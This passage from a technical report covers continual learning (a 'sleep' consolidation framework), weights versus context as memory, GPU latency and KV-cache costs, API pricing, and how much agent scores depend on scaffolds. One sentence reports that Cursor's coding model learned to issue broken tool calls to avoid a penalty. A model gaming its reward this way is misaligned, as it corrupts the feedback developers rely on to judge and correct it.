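Google Research's October 2026 post, *The sleep framework*, presents its framework as a way for models to take in new facts continuously without losing old abilities. The framework builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of nested learning problems. The network contains a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The faster blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slower ones are more stable.

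In the active phase, the model reads and responds as usual. Attention handles the immediate context, and the blocks update on their schedules. Each update may overwrite something that a fast block has learned, so the model first stops taking input and consolidates:

1. The software computes the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. In the next slower block, it unlocks a small set of unused weights, called an expert, which has the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter.
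3. It trains only this expert, until the model with the pending update and the new expert behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the pending update and clears the experts that the fast block had collected in earlier sleeps.

In the third step, the old version of the model acts as a teacher and the new version as a student. The student writes text, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Behrouz and colleagues found that this stored the knowledge but that the student made poor use of it. They therefore added an imitation exercise in which the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and has to continue it. It earns a reward if its continuation has the same meaning as the teacher's and a further reward for similar wording. Training maximises

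(1 − α) × reward − α × difference between student and teacher

where people choose α, the balance between the two parts. The network doesn't physically grow, because the developers build in the spare weights from the start and keep them switched off. The slowest block has no slower one to pass its knowledge to, so its spare weights would presumably run out in a system that kept learning for years.

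The second stage of sleep is self-improvement, or "dreaming", which extends SEAL. The model generates practice texts from recent material, with a randomly chosen expert switched on to encourage unexpected combinations. The software estimates how strongly each text would affect the weights and keeps the highest-scoring ones, plus a few chosen at random for variety. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the texts that improved a copy's performance. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses "dreaming" for a different process, which reorganises an agent's stored memory and corrects mistakes in it.

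Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation alone on several problems. In one, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters learned to sort text into a growing number of categories, such as the 77 kinds of request in a set of banking queries. The sleeping model beat in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation and a method that uses a separate external learner. In another, the model was taught Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from its pre-training. With in-context learning alone, performance fell sharply once the model had to handle both, almost to its level before any teaching. With three consolidation stages, the model did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot at least one language and scored lower there than with in-context learning.

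They also tested mathematical reasoning with competition problems. The scores for Qwen3-8B are averages over 16 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 73.8 | 68.1 | 42.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.5 | 66.4 | 43.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 76.4 | 68.1 | 44.9 |
| Self-distillation (OPSD) | 76.6 | 67.4 | 45.1 |
| Consolidation without the extra weights | 78.2 | 67.9 | 44.9 |
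| Full consolidation | 79.2 | 69.0 | 46.1 |

Consolidation scored highest each time, but often narrowly. AIME has 30 problems a year, so its 0.9-point gain over the released model on AIME 2025 is about a quarter of a problem. The extra weights, the main novelty, account for only about a point on each test.

With dreaming included, the framework scored 48.9% on the single SQuAD passages and 46.2% on the set of 200, two or three points above SEAL. Without dreaming it scored about 36% on both, so most of the ability to learn new facts comes from the generated training data. On a set of visual puzzles, sleep succeeded 80% of the time, SEAL 72.5% and in-context learning never. This test used a 1-billion-parameter model on eight puzzles, after the researchers had excluded ones that seemed unsolvable. At five attempts per puzzle, sleep succeeded 32 times and SEAL 29.

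The most striking result is on BABILong, a test that hides facts in very long texts. The sleeping model remained accurate up to 10 million tokens, while Titans declined sharply after about 1 million. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) describes Titans as another design that updates its memory while it runs. Both models were trained specifically for this test, and the sleeping model did much worse without that training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini failed at much shorter lengths, but they had no such training and are now old models.

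The language test is the best evidence that sleep protects earlier learning, because the model had to keep one new skill while it learned another. But the test covered only two languages, and none of these models had more than 8 billion parameters. The experiments don't show whether the method would keep working over months of varied tasks.

### What carries over from weights and from context?

Tandon and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in fairly controlled experiments. They trained models of the same size on the same data, some of which kept earlier text available through full attention while others compressed it into their weights. In one test, they hid a passkey in a long, unrelated text and asked the models for it at the end.

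| Length of text (tokens) | Passkeys found with full attention | Passkeys found with test-time training | Share of the text still in the attention window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6% |

The last two columns are almost identical. The model with changing weights found the passkey about as often as the passkey lay within its attention window, so the updates seem to have preserved almost none of the passkeys outside it. A passkey is unrelated to the surrounding text, and compression tends to discard such details.

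Yet the same model predicted ordinary text better than the one with full attention, throughout a context of 128,000 tokens. It had retained something useful about the books, perhaps their subject and style, though it couldn't reproduce passages from them. But most of the advantage came from early tokens and was already present before the first update, so the result doesn't prove that weights generalise better than context. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a model that will be updated can specialise in the text at hand, whereas fixed weights have to suit everything that might come later.

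The approach's poor recall may not be permanent either. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports over 90% accuracy on a passkey test at eight times the length used in training, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

The SQuAD results show a different limit. Plain fine-tuning on a passage gained only 1.5 points, while SEAL gained nearly 15. This is probably because plain fine-tuning makes the passage itself more probable, but the questions are worded differently and often need a small inference. A model with the passage in its context can make that inference when the question arrives. In-weight learning seems to need much of the inference done in advance, by training on text that already spells out the consequences.

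Xu and colleagues' theorem is about whether a learner can combine facts it encountered separately, which the passkey and SQuAD tests don't measure. The tests do suggest that an exact account code belongs in a note, while a company's general coding style might be a better candidate for the weights.

### Products that learn from their users

Few AI products update their weights continuously from live use. Users usually get new weights when a developer releases a new version. In an October 2026 post, Google Research still described language models as largely static once deployed.

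Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is an exception. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, it described what it calls real-time reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. It can produce a new version as often as every five hours.

daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post gives modest gains for Composer 1.5. The agent's edits survived 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Training on live reactions also taught the model some tricks, such as issuing broken tool calls to avoid a penalty.

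Even this is closer to very frequent retraining than to an agent that remembers what it did that week. Cursor pools the experience of many users into a shared model, so one customer's rounding fault would have little influence on the next version. Cursor also plans to make versions that specialise in a single organisation's work.

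## What do latency, bandwidth and context length cost?

The commenter in the 2023 forum exchange saw delay as a serious obstacle to keeping data outside the model. One way to test this is to compare the delay with the time a model takes to write one token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second, which is about one every 19 milliseconds (ms).

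### How long a lookup takes

Latency is the wait before requested data starts to arrive, and bandwidth is the limit on how much arrives per second. Large models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have a little memory on the processor chip and much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Any other data has to come from another GPU, the host computer's ordinary memory, a disk or the network.

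| Where the data is | Wait before it arrives | Wait compared with one token | Data per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the GPU chip | 0.02 microseconds (µs) | A millionth | 16 TB |
| HBM beside the chip | 0.4 µs | 1/50,000 | 8 TB (Blackwell), 22 TB (Rubin) |
| Another GPU in the rack | About 1 µs (typical) | 1/19,000 | 1.8 TB (Blackwell), 3.6 TB (Rubin) |
| Solid-state drive (SSD) | 10–100 µs | 1/1,900 to 1/190 | 4 GB |
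| Web search | About 1 second (typical) | 53 tokens | A few pages of text |

Blackwell and Rubin are NVIDIA's two latest generations of GPU. The waits for on-chip memory and HBM come from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025), which measured them in clock cycles on an older NVIDIA chip, the H100. The approximate SSD figures come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The on-chip bandwidth comes from *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025), and the other GPU bandwidths come from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The two values marked "typical" are rough orders of magnitude.

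### Once per task or at every step

A coding agent that works for an hour and makes 100 web searches spends about 100 seconds waiting for them, less than 3% of the hour. Reading a saved note from an SSD takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to write one token. Writing a 30-token tool call to request the note takes more than half a second, roughly 10,000 times as long as the disk takes to respond.

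Waiting matters more if the model needs a lookup for every token. With a one-second web search each time, a 500-token answer would take over eight minutes instead of ten seconds. But a lookup in the host computer's memory is fast enough, and some models already do this. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a design that gives a network large tables of trained vectors. Software turns the last few tokens into a row number, and the network uses the vector in that row. Since the row number depends only on the text, the software can start fetching the row while earlier layers are still computing. A table deeper in the network leaves more time for the fetch, but the model performs better when the table comes early.

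*Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) measured these lookups on a system with two tables occupying 190 GiB of host memory. Fetching the rows took 20–160 µs, under 1% of a 17–30 ms generation step. Other versions keep the tables on SSDs, or in a pool of memory that several machines share, as *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes. Engram tables sit outside the GPU, but they are still weights because training sets them. So distant storage can slow a system's access to its weights as well as to its notes.

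Prefetching works only if the data needed is known in advance. Suppose each layer of an 80-layer network must fetch data that depends on the previous layer's result. At 19 ms per token, each layer has about 0.24 ms. An SSD that responds in 50 µs would add 4 ms per token, or about a fifth. A database elsewhere in the data centre that responds in 1 ms would add 80 ms, so each token would take about five times as long. A one-second web search at every layer would add 80 seconds per token.

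The commenter's claim is therefore wrong for agents that read notes, files or databases a few times per task, which is how nearly all external memory works today. It does hold for a network that has to read from a distant store in the middle of its internal computation, when the data required can't be predicted in advance. Faster models would strengthen the claim. At 1,000 tokens per second, a one-second search would take as long as generating 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the slowest Engram lookup would take 16% of a step unless the software hid the delay.

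### The size of the KV cache

Attention is itself a lookup at every layer, and a conventional transformer reads the whole KV cache for each token it writes. Latency hardly matters here, because the cache is in HBM and the GPU reads it in long, predictable runs. What matters is the amount of data:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, and the head dimension is the length of each head's vectors. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes

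2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB, so 100,000 tokens take 33 GB. The formula agrees well with practice. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports about 0.148 MB per token for a model with 36 layers and otherwise the same dimensions, and the formula gives 0.147 MB.

A Blackwell GPU reads about 8 TB per second, so it needs 4.1 ms to read 33 GB, a noticeable but not prohibitive part of the 19 ms each token takes. Space is the tighter limit. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 192 GB of HBM (*Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, 2026), so six users' 33 GB caches wouldn't fit on it even without the model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), researchers put 10,000 documents, about 0.95 million tokens, into the context of a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The cache took about 101 GiB, some 90 times as much as the model, and they had to spread it over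 eight GPUs. Answering a query took 4.51 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for 500 documents.

Newer designs make the cache much smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, with a context window of up to a million tokens. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token. Only four of the model's 40 layers produce entries for this cache, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four produce one entry for every two tokens and the fourth produces one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry contains a vector of 512 numbers and a shorter vector of 128 numbers used for searching. Each number takes half a byte. With some added scaling factors, an entry takes 356 bytes, so 2.5 entries take 890 bytes.

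| | Conventional design above | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cache per token | 327,680 bytes | 890 bytes |
| Cache for 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 89 MB |
| Time to read it from HBM at 8 TB per second | 4.1 ms | 0.011 ms |
| Time to read it from HBM at 22 TB per second | 1.5 ms | 0.004 ms |
| Time to load it from an SSD at 4 GB per second | 8.2 seconds | 0.022 seconds |

For each token, each layer of DeepSeek's model attends only to the 512 cache entries that rank highest in a quick search, plus the 128 most recent tokens. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter. DeepSeek reports that the model outperforms its predecessor, whose cache was about four times as large. But the new model is considerably larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much, if at all, the compression reduces quality.

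With a cache this small, an SSD can serve as practical external memory for an agent's working state between calls. Loading 89 MB takes about as long as writing one token. DeepSeek keeps users' main caches on SSDs for at least 72 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, NVIDIA sells storage racks for the same purpose and claims they can raise throughput up to fivefold.

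### Why writing costs more than reading

When a model reads a prompt, the GPU processes its tokens together, so it can fetch each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. When the model writes, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the GPU fetches the weights again for each one. The processor spends much of this time waiting for memory. Ma and Patterson point out that the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is widening. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold by one measure, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

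Providers reduce the waste by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. The GPU fetches a weight once and applies it to every user's current token. The users can't share their KV caches in the same way, because each has a different conversation. If *W* is the size of the weights, *C* is the size of one user's cache and *B* is the number of users in the batch, the data that the GPU has to read per generated token is

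*W*/*B* + *C*

An 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. Running a batch of any size would need several GPUs.

| Users in the batch | Data read per token, 1,000-token context | Data read per token, 100,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 GB | 173 GB |
| 8 | 18 GB | 50 GB |
| 64 | 2.5 GB | 35 GB |

Batching 64 users makes each token more than 50 times cheaper to generate when contexts are short, but only five times cheaper when they are long, because the caches then account for most of the cost. A compressed cache like DeepSeek's restores most of the benefit. The table's figures are for models that use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so users share fewer weights and gain less from batching.

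Batching is a strong economic reason to keep lessons outside the weights. If each customer had a fully retrained copy of the model, the provider would have to store 140 GB per customer, and the GPU would have to read all 140 GB for every token it generated for each of them. An adapter avoids most of this because customers still share the main weights. But an adapter with 3% as many weights as this model would take 4.2 GB, as much as the cache for about 13,000 tokens. If the lessons fit into fewer tokens than that, leaving them in the context takes less memory.

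Compressed caches further strengthen the case for context over adapters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters to generate each token. An adapter 3% of that size, at one byte per weight, would take 480 MB, enough to hold the cache for about 540,000 tokens. Much smaller adapters exist and may be good enough for a narrow skill, so context may not always use less memory.

New memory hardware may also favour fixed weights. Manufacturers have proposed high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in SSDs close to the GPU. It would hold 16 times as much as HBM and deliver data about as fast, according to *SlipStream* (2026), but writing to it would be 100 to 1,000 times slower. Repeated writing also wears it out. Ma and Patterson therefore recommend it for frozen weights and slowly changing context, such as a database of code. A model that updated its weights every thousand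 tokens would have to keep at least the changing ones in scarce HBM.

### What providers charge

Providers charge by the token, and their prices reflect the difference between reading input and writing output. With prompt caching, they keep the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins with the same text. The table lists prices per million tokens from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, as of October and November 2026.

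| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cached price as a share of fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 1/20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 1/40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 1/20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 1/10 |

OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store a cache for GPT-6.2 Astra for 30 minutes, or $20 for 12 hours. Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens of context calls this model 200 times in one job. Without caching, the input would cost $160. With caching, it would cost about $9, provided the cache doesn't expire between calls: $1 to store the context at the 30-minute rate, and 4 cents for each of the other 199 calls. New material would add a little. Writing 100,000 tokens of output would cost $4.

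A saved cache pays for itself quickly. In the experiments in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, reusing one was cheaper than processing the text again by the second reading. This assumed that the cache was already in memory. If it has to come from slower storage, the loading time counts against it, and *KVShareArena* (2026) gives a formula for the number of readings needed:

readings = time to build the cache / (time to process the text afresh − time to answer with the cache − time to load it)

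If loading a cache takes as long as the computation it replaces, caching saves no time, however often the cache is reused. Caching works best when demand is uneven. *KVShareArena* cites a workload in which the most popular 3% of documents served 60% of requests.

Retrieval is cheap too. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge one cent per web search, plus the usual price for the tokens the search returns. OpenAI charges a quarter of a cent to search a customer's own files. But it has closed fine-tuning to new users, so a new customer can't pay OpenAI to put lessons into a model's weights.

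### When does training pay for itself?

A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token. Reading *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters therefore takes about 2*NL* operations. Training on the same tokens takes about 6*NL* per pass, because it also requires computing gradients, which takes roughly twice as many operations as reading.

One training pass over a document is rarely enough, as the SQuAD experiments showed. If a document needs 100 passes, or 100 rewrites of the same length, training takes 600*NL* operations, the same number as reading the document 300 times. If rereading a cached document takes a tenth as many operations as reading it afresh, training saves computation only after 3,000 readings.

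Cached text used to cost about a tenth of the full input price, but the best models now have bigger discounts. Training on a document becomes cheaper than rereading it after 6,000 readings at GPT-6.2 Astra's discount, and after 12,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's. These figures are based on prices, which may not track costs. Every call to the model counts as a reading, so an agent that makes 200 calls per job would reach 12,000 readings in 60 jobs. A document that someone consults once a day would usually fall out of the cache between readings, so training on it would become cheaper after 300 readings, or about ten months.

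Training can quickly save more compute than it uses when many people use the result. *PrefillShare* (2026) describes three specialised models trained to share one KV cache. The training took 12.1 GPU-hours, and a busy service saved that much GPU time within a few hours. Training a model on something only one company needs would take longer to recover the compute, because the result would be used far less often.

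The calculation leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way.

Reading a long document takes more computation than the 2*NL* estimate, because each token also has to attend to all the earlier ones. If the 70-billion-parameter model above has 64 query heads, attention to 100,000 tokens adds about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations to the estimated 1.4 × 10¹⁶, almost doubling the computation for a fresh reading. A model trained on short extracts largely avoids this extra computation, and designs like DeepSeek's reduce it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also uses only 8 billion parameters to read but 16 billion to write. If training uses all 16 billion, it saves computation overall only after replacing about 600 fresh readings.

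Retrieval further strengthens the case for external memory. If an agent retrieves only the 1,000 tokens it needs from a 100,000-token manual for each question, it reads a hundredth of what it would by loading the whole manual. Training on the whole manual would then take a hundred times as many questions to save compute overall.

For short documents, testing may cost more than training. At $8 per million tokens, one fresh reading of a 10,000-token handbook costs 8 cents, so 300 readings cost $24. If training also cost $24, an hour of an engineer's time to check the new weights for damage could easily cost more. If testing cost $100, training would have to replace another 50,000 cached readings of the handbook on Claude Fable 5.2 to recover that amount. Preventing the model from forgetting what it already knew also adds to the cost.

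Facts that change may never be worth training into a model's weights. If agents read a price list 50 times a day and the company revises it every month, they read each version about 1,500 times. That is enough to justify training if the model processes the list from scratch each time, but not if the list is cached. Removing the old prices from the weights may also take more work than adding them did.

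A middle way is to train a small KV cache instead of the weights. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) gave each document its own trained cache, called a cartridge. A model generates questions about the document, and the target model answers them with the text in its context. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the target model gives similar answers with the cartridge in place of the text. The model's weights never change, so all users can still share them. In one test, training took 80 passes over the generated questions, so 100 passes is a reasonable assumption for this kind of learning.

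The table shows percentage accuracy for cartridges of different sizes. LongHealth questions are about patient records, and FinQA questions require calculations from companies' financial reports.

| Test | No document | Cartridge, 100 times smaller | Cartridge, 20 times smaller | Cartridge, half the size | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 37.5 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| FinQA | 2.9 | 23.0 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 66.8 |

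Cartridges kept most of what the model needed from the patient records, even when they were very small, but they lost many of the exact figures in the financial reports. The passkey test of learning in weights showed a similar weakness. Cartridges can also interfere with each other. When Hardalov and colleagues trained 20 patients' cartridges separately and loaded them all at once, accuracy fell to 26.0%, below the score with no document. Training them together raised it to 77.8%. A hospital could in principle update one patient's cartridge alone, but it might have to include some of the others in the training to keep them compatible.

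## How much ability comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

Storing text outside a model's weights takes few resources, but it may not make the system more capable. When a coding agent fixes a bug, the model and the scaffold both contribute, so the agent's score alone doesn't show how much each adds. To measure this, researchers change one at a time while keeping the other fixed.

### Changing one part at a time

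*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes both kinds of comparison. It tests agents on professional computer work, such as programming machine tools and preparing financial workbooks. The table shows the percentage of its 152 public tasks that each of two models fully completed with different harnesses.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gap between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 20.7 | 20.4 | 0.3 |
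| ALE-Claw | 23.0 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| OpenClaw | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| The model maker's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 24.0 | 13.2 | 10.8 |

The two models score almost the same in Cursor but nearly 11 points apart in their makers' own harnesses, so the share of ability that comes from the model is not fixed.

*Agents' Last Exam* concludes that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. Fourteen models scored between 4.3% and 21.1% in the same harness, OpenClaw, while five harnesses scored between 19.1% and 24.0% with the same model, GPT-5.5. But the threefold ratio depends on including weak models. The best five models in OpenClaw are only 7 points apart, about the same as the gap between Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst harnesses.

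Most of these pairings ran only once, so some of the differences may be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much results vary by chance by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They tested seven models in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%.

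A sample of 45 tasks can hide quite large differences, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of twelve comparisons, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between two harnesses. The largest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, probably in part because OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that hits the length limit. But on the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

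The harness can affect cost more than it affects success rates. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a 40-fold range in tokens per solved task, although success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

### Why token budgets matter

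A scaffold can raise a score just by using more tokens. In the table above, Codex scored 3.3 points higher than Cursor when both ran GPT-5.5, but it used more than ten times as many tokens and cost about three times as much.

This problem is worst for systems that combine several copies of a model. In a debate, for example, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment with 14 pairings of model and benchmark. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. Taking the most common of the five agents' opening answers gave 74.7%, so the debate lowered accuracy despite using extra computation.

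If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before revising its own, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate attempts:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = ½, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 attempts, so a fair test would let the single model make 20 attempts. In the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, multi-agent systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts.

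*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. To explain this, Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that a message an agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. Their explanation assumes that a single agent uses its whole context well, so dividing the work may help if the context is long or noisy.

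Equal budgets can mislead too. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three of Liu and Han's harnesses solved about 83% of the easier tasks. When Liu and Han rescored the runs, counting any that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, Claude Code fell to 53.5% and mini-SWE-agent to 33.7%. The new scores mostly reflected how much the agent wrote in each harness. Raising the budget and checking whether the score changes is often more informative.

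### Results from independent evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether commercial scaffolds increase a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, as in Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of resamples of the data. Quadrupling its token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because they are designed for use with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help even though there was no user.

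Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports larger effects. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* found that switching scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of that difference may be chance, since Liu and Han cite work in which ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. Epoch also says that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. But Epoch improved the test environments and raised the token limits at the same time, so the scaffold may not account for the whole increase.

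Another weakness of public benchmarks is that models may have seen the solutions in training. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) therefore used 80 private or recent coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one called deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Changing the model made more difference, since DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 19.7% in deepagents. The averages for Opus may hide opposite effects. In Anthropic's harness, it scored 9 points lower than in deepagents on repository tasks and 24 points higher on programming-contest tasks. However, Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest tasks.

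The scaffold matters much more when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens and compared two ways of handling a full window. With the same weights, shortening old tool results and stepping in when the agent got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

### Recursive Language Models

A scaffold can also help with inputs that are too long for even a large context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the input out of the window altogether. A recursive language model (RLM) works like this:

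1. Software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words.
2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example by searching for a phrase or splitting the text into chapters.
3. The code can call a language model on any piece of the text. It can do this in a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of calls.
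4. The code saves its results in new variables, and the model sees a shortened version of anything it prints.
5. The process ends when the model gives an answer or names the variable that contains it. The answer can therefore be longer than anything the model could write in one call.

Suppose a company wants to know which of 5,000 complaints describe the same fault. An ordinary agent might read until its context window fills, summarize what it has read and continue. An RLM can write a loop that calls a model to label each complaint, then use ordinary code to compare the labels.

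At recursion depth 0, the code can't call a model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, each call can open its own Python session and make further calls.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested RLMs on four main tasks. CodeQA consists of questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens. Each BrowseComp-Plus question comes with 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, and its answer draws on several of them. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every entry in a 131,000-token list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list. GPT-5's context window holds 272,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets where reported.

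| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Agent that summarizes as it reads | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
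| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

GPT-5 controlled all the systems in the table. The RLMs sent their calls to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and the summarizing agent used the still smaller GPT-5-nano for its summaries, which may have hurt its performance.

On the first two tasks, most of the benefit comes from keeping the input outside the context window. OpenCode did slightly better than the RLMs when it could read the input from a file. Recursion matters more when the system has to judge the meaning of every entry. On OOLONG, the RLM that couldn't call other models scored lower than GPT-5 alone, and allowing calls added 20 points. RLMs had their clearest advantage on OOLONG-Pairs, where deeper recursion helped.

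Some failures were expensive, which the average costs don't show. At depth 1 on BrowseComp-Plus, the standard deviation of the cost was $1.22, more than the average. Qwen3-Coder, the other main model in the tests, needed a warning not to make thousands of calls for simple tasks. Its score on CodeQA fell from 66.0 at depth 0 to 44.0 at depth 3, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab blame on coding errors that spread through the nested calls.

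An RLM can also help with long reasoning about a short input. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of linked parts, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints from the researchers on how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6%.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication with 20 questions per condition, had mixed results. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 improved from 0% to 42.1% as an RLM, but the zero is misleading because the model had found answers and presented them in the wrong format. Kimi K2 fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. On a simple search for one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 100% to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while the time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 344.5 seconds.

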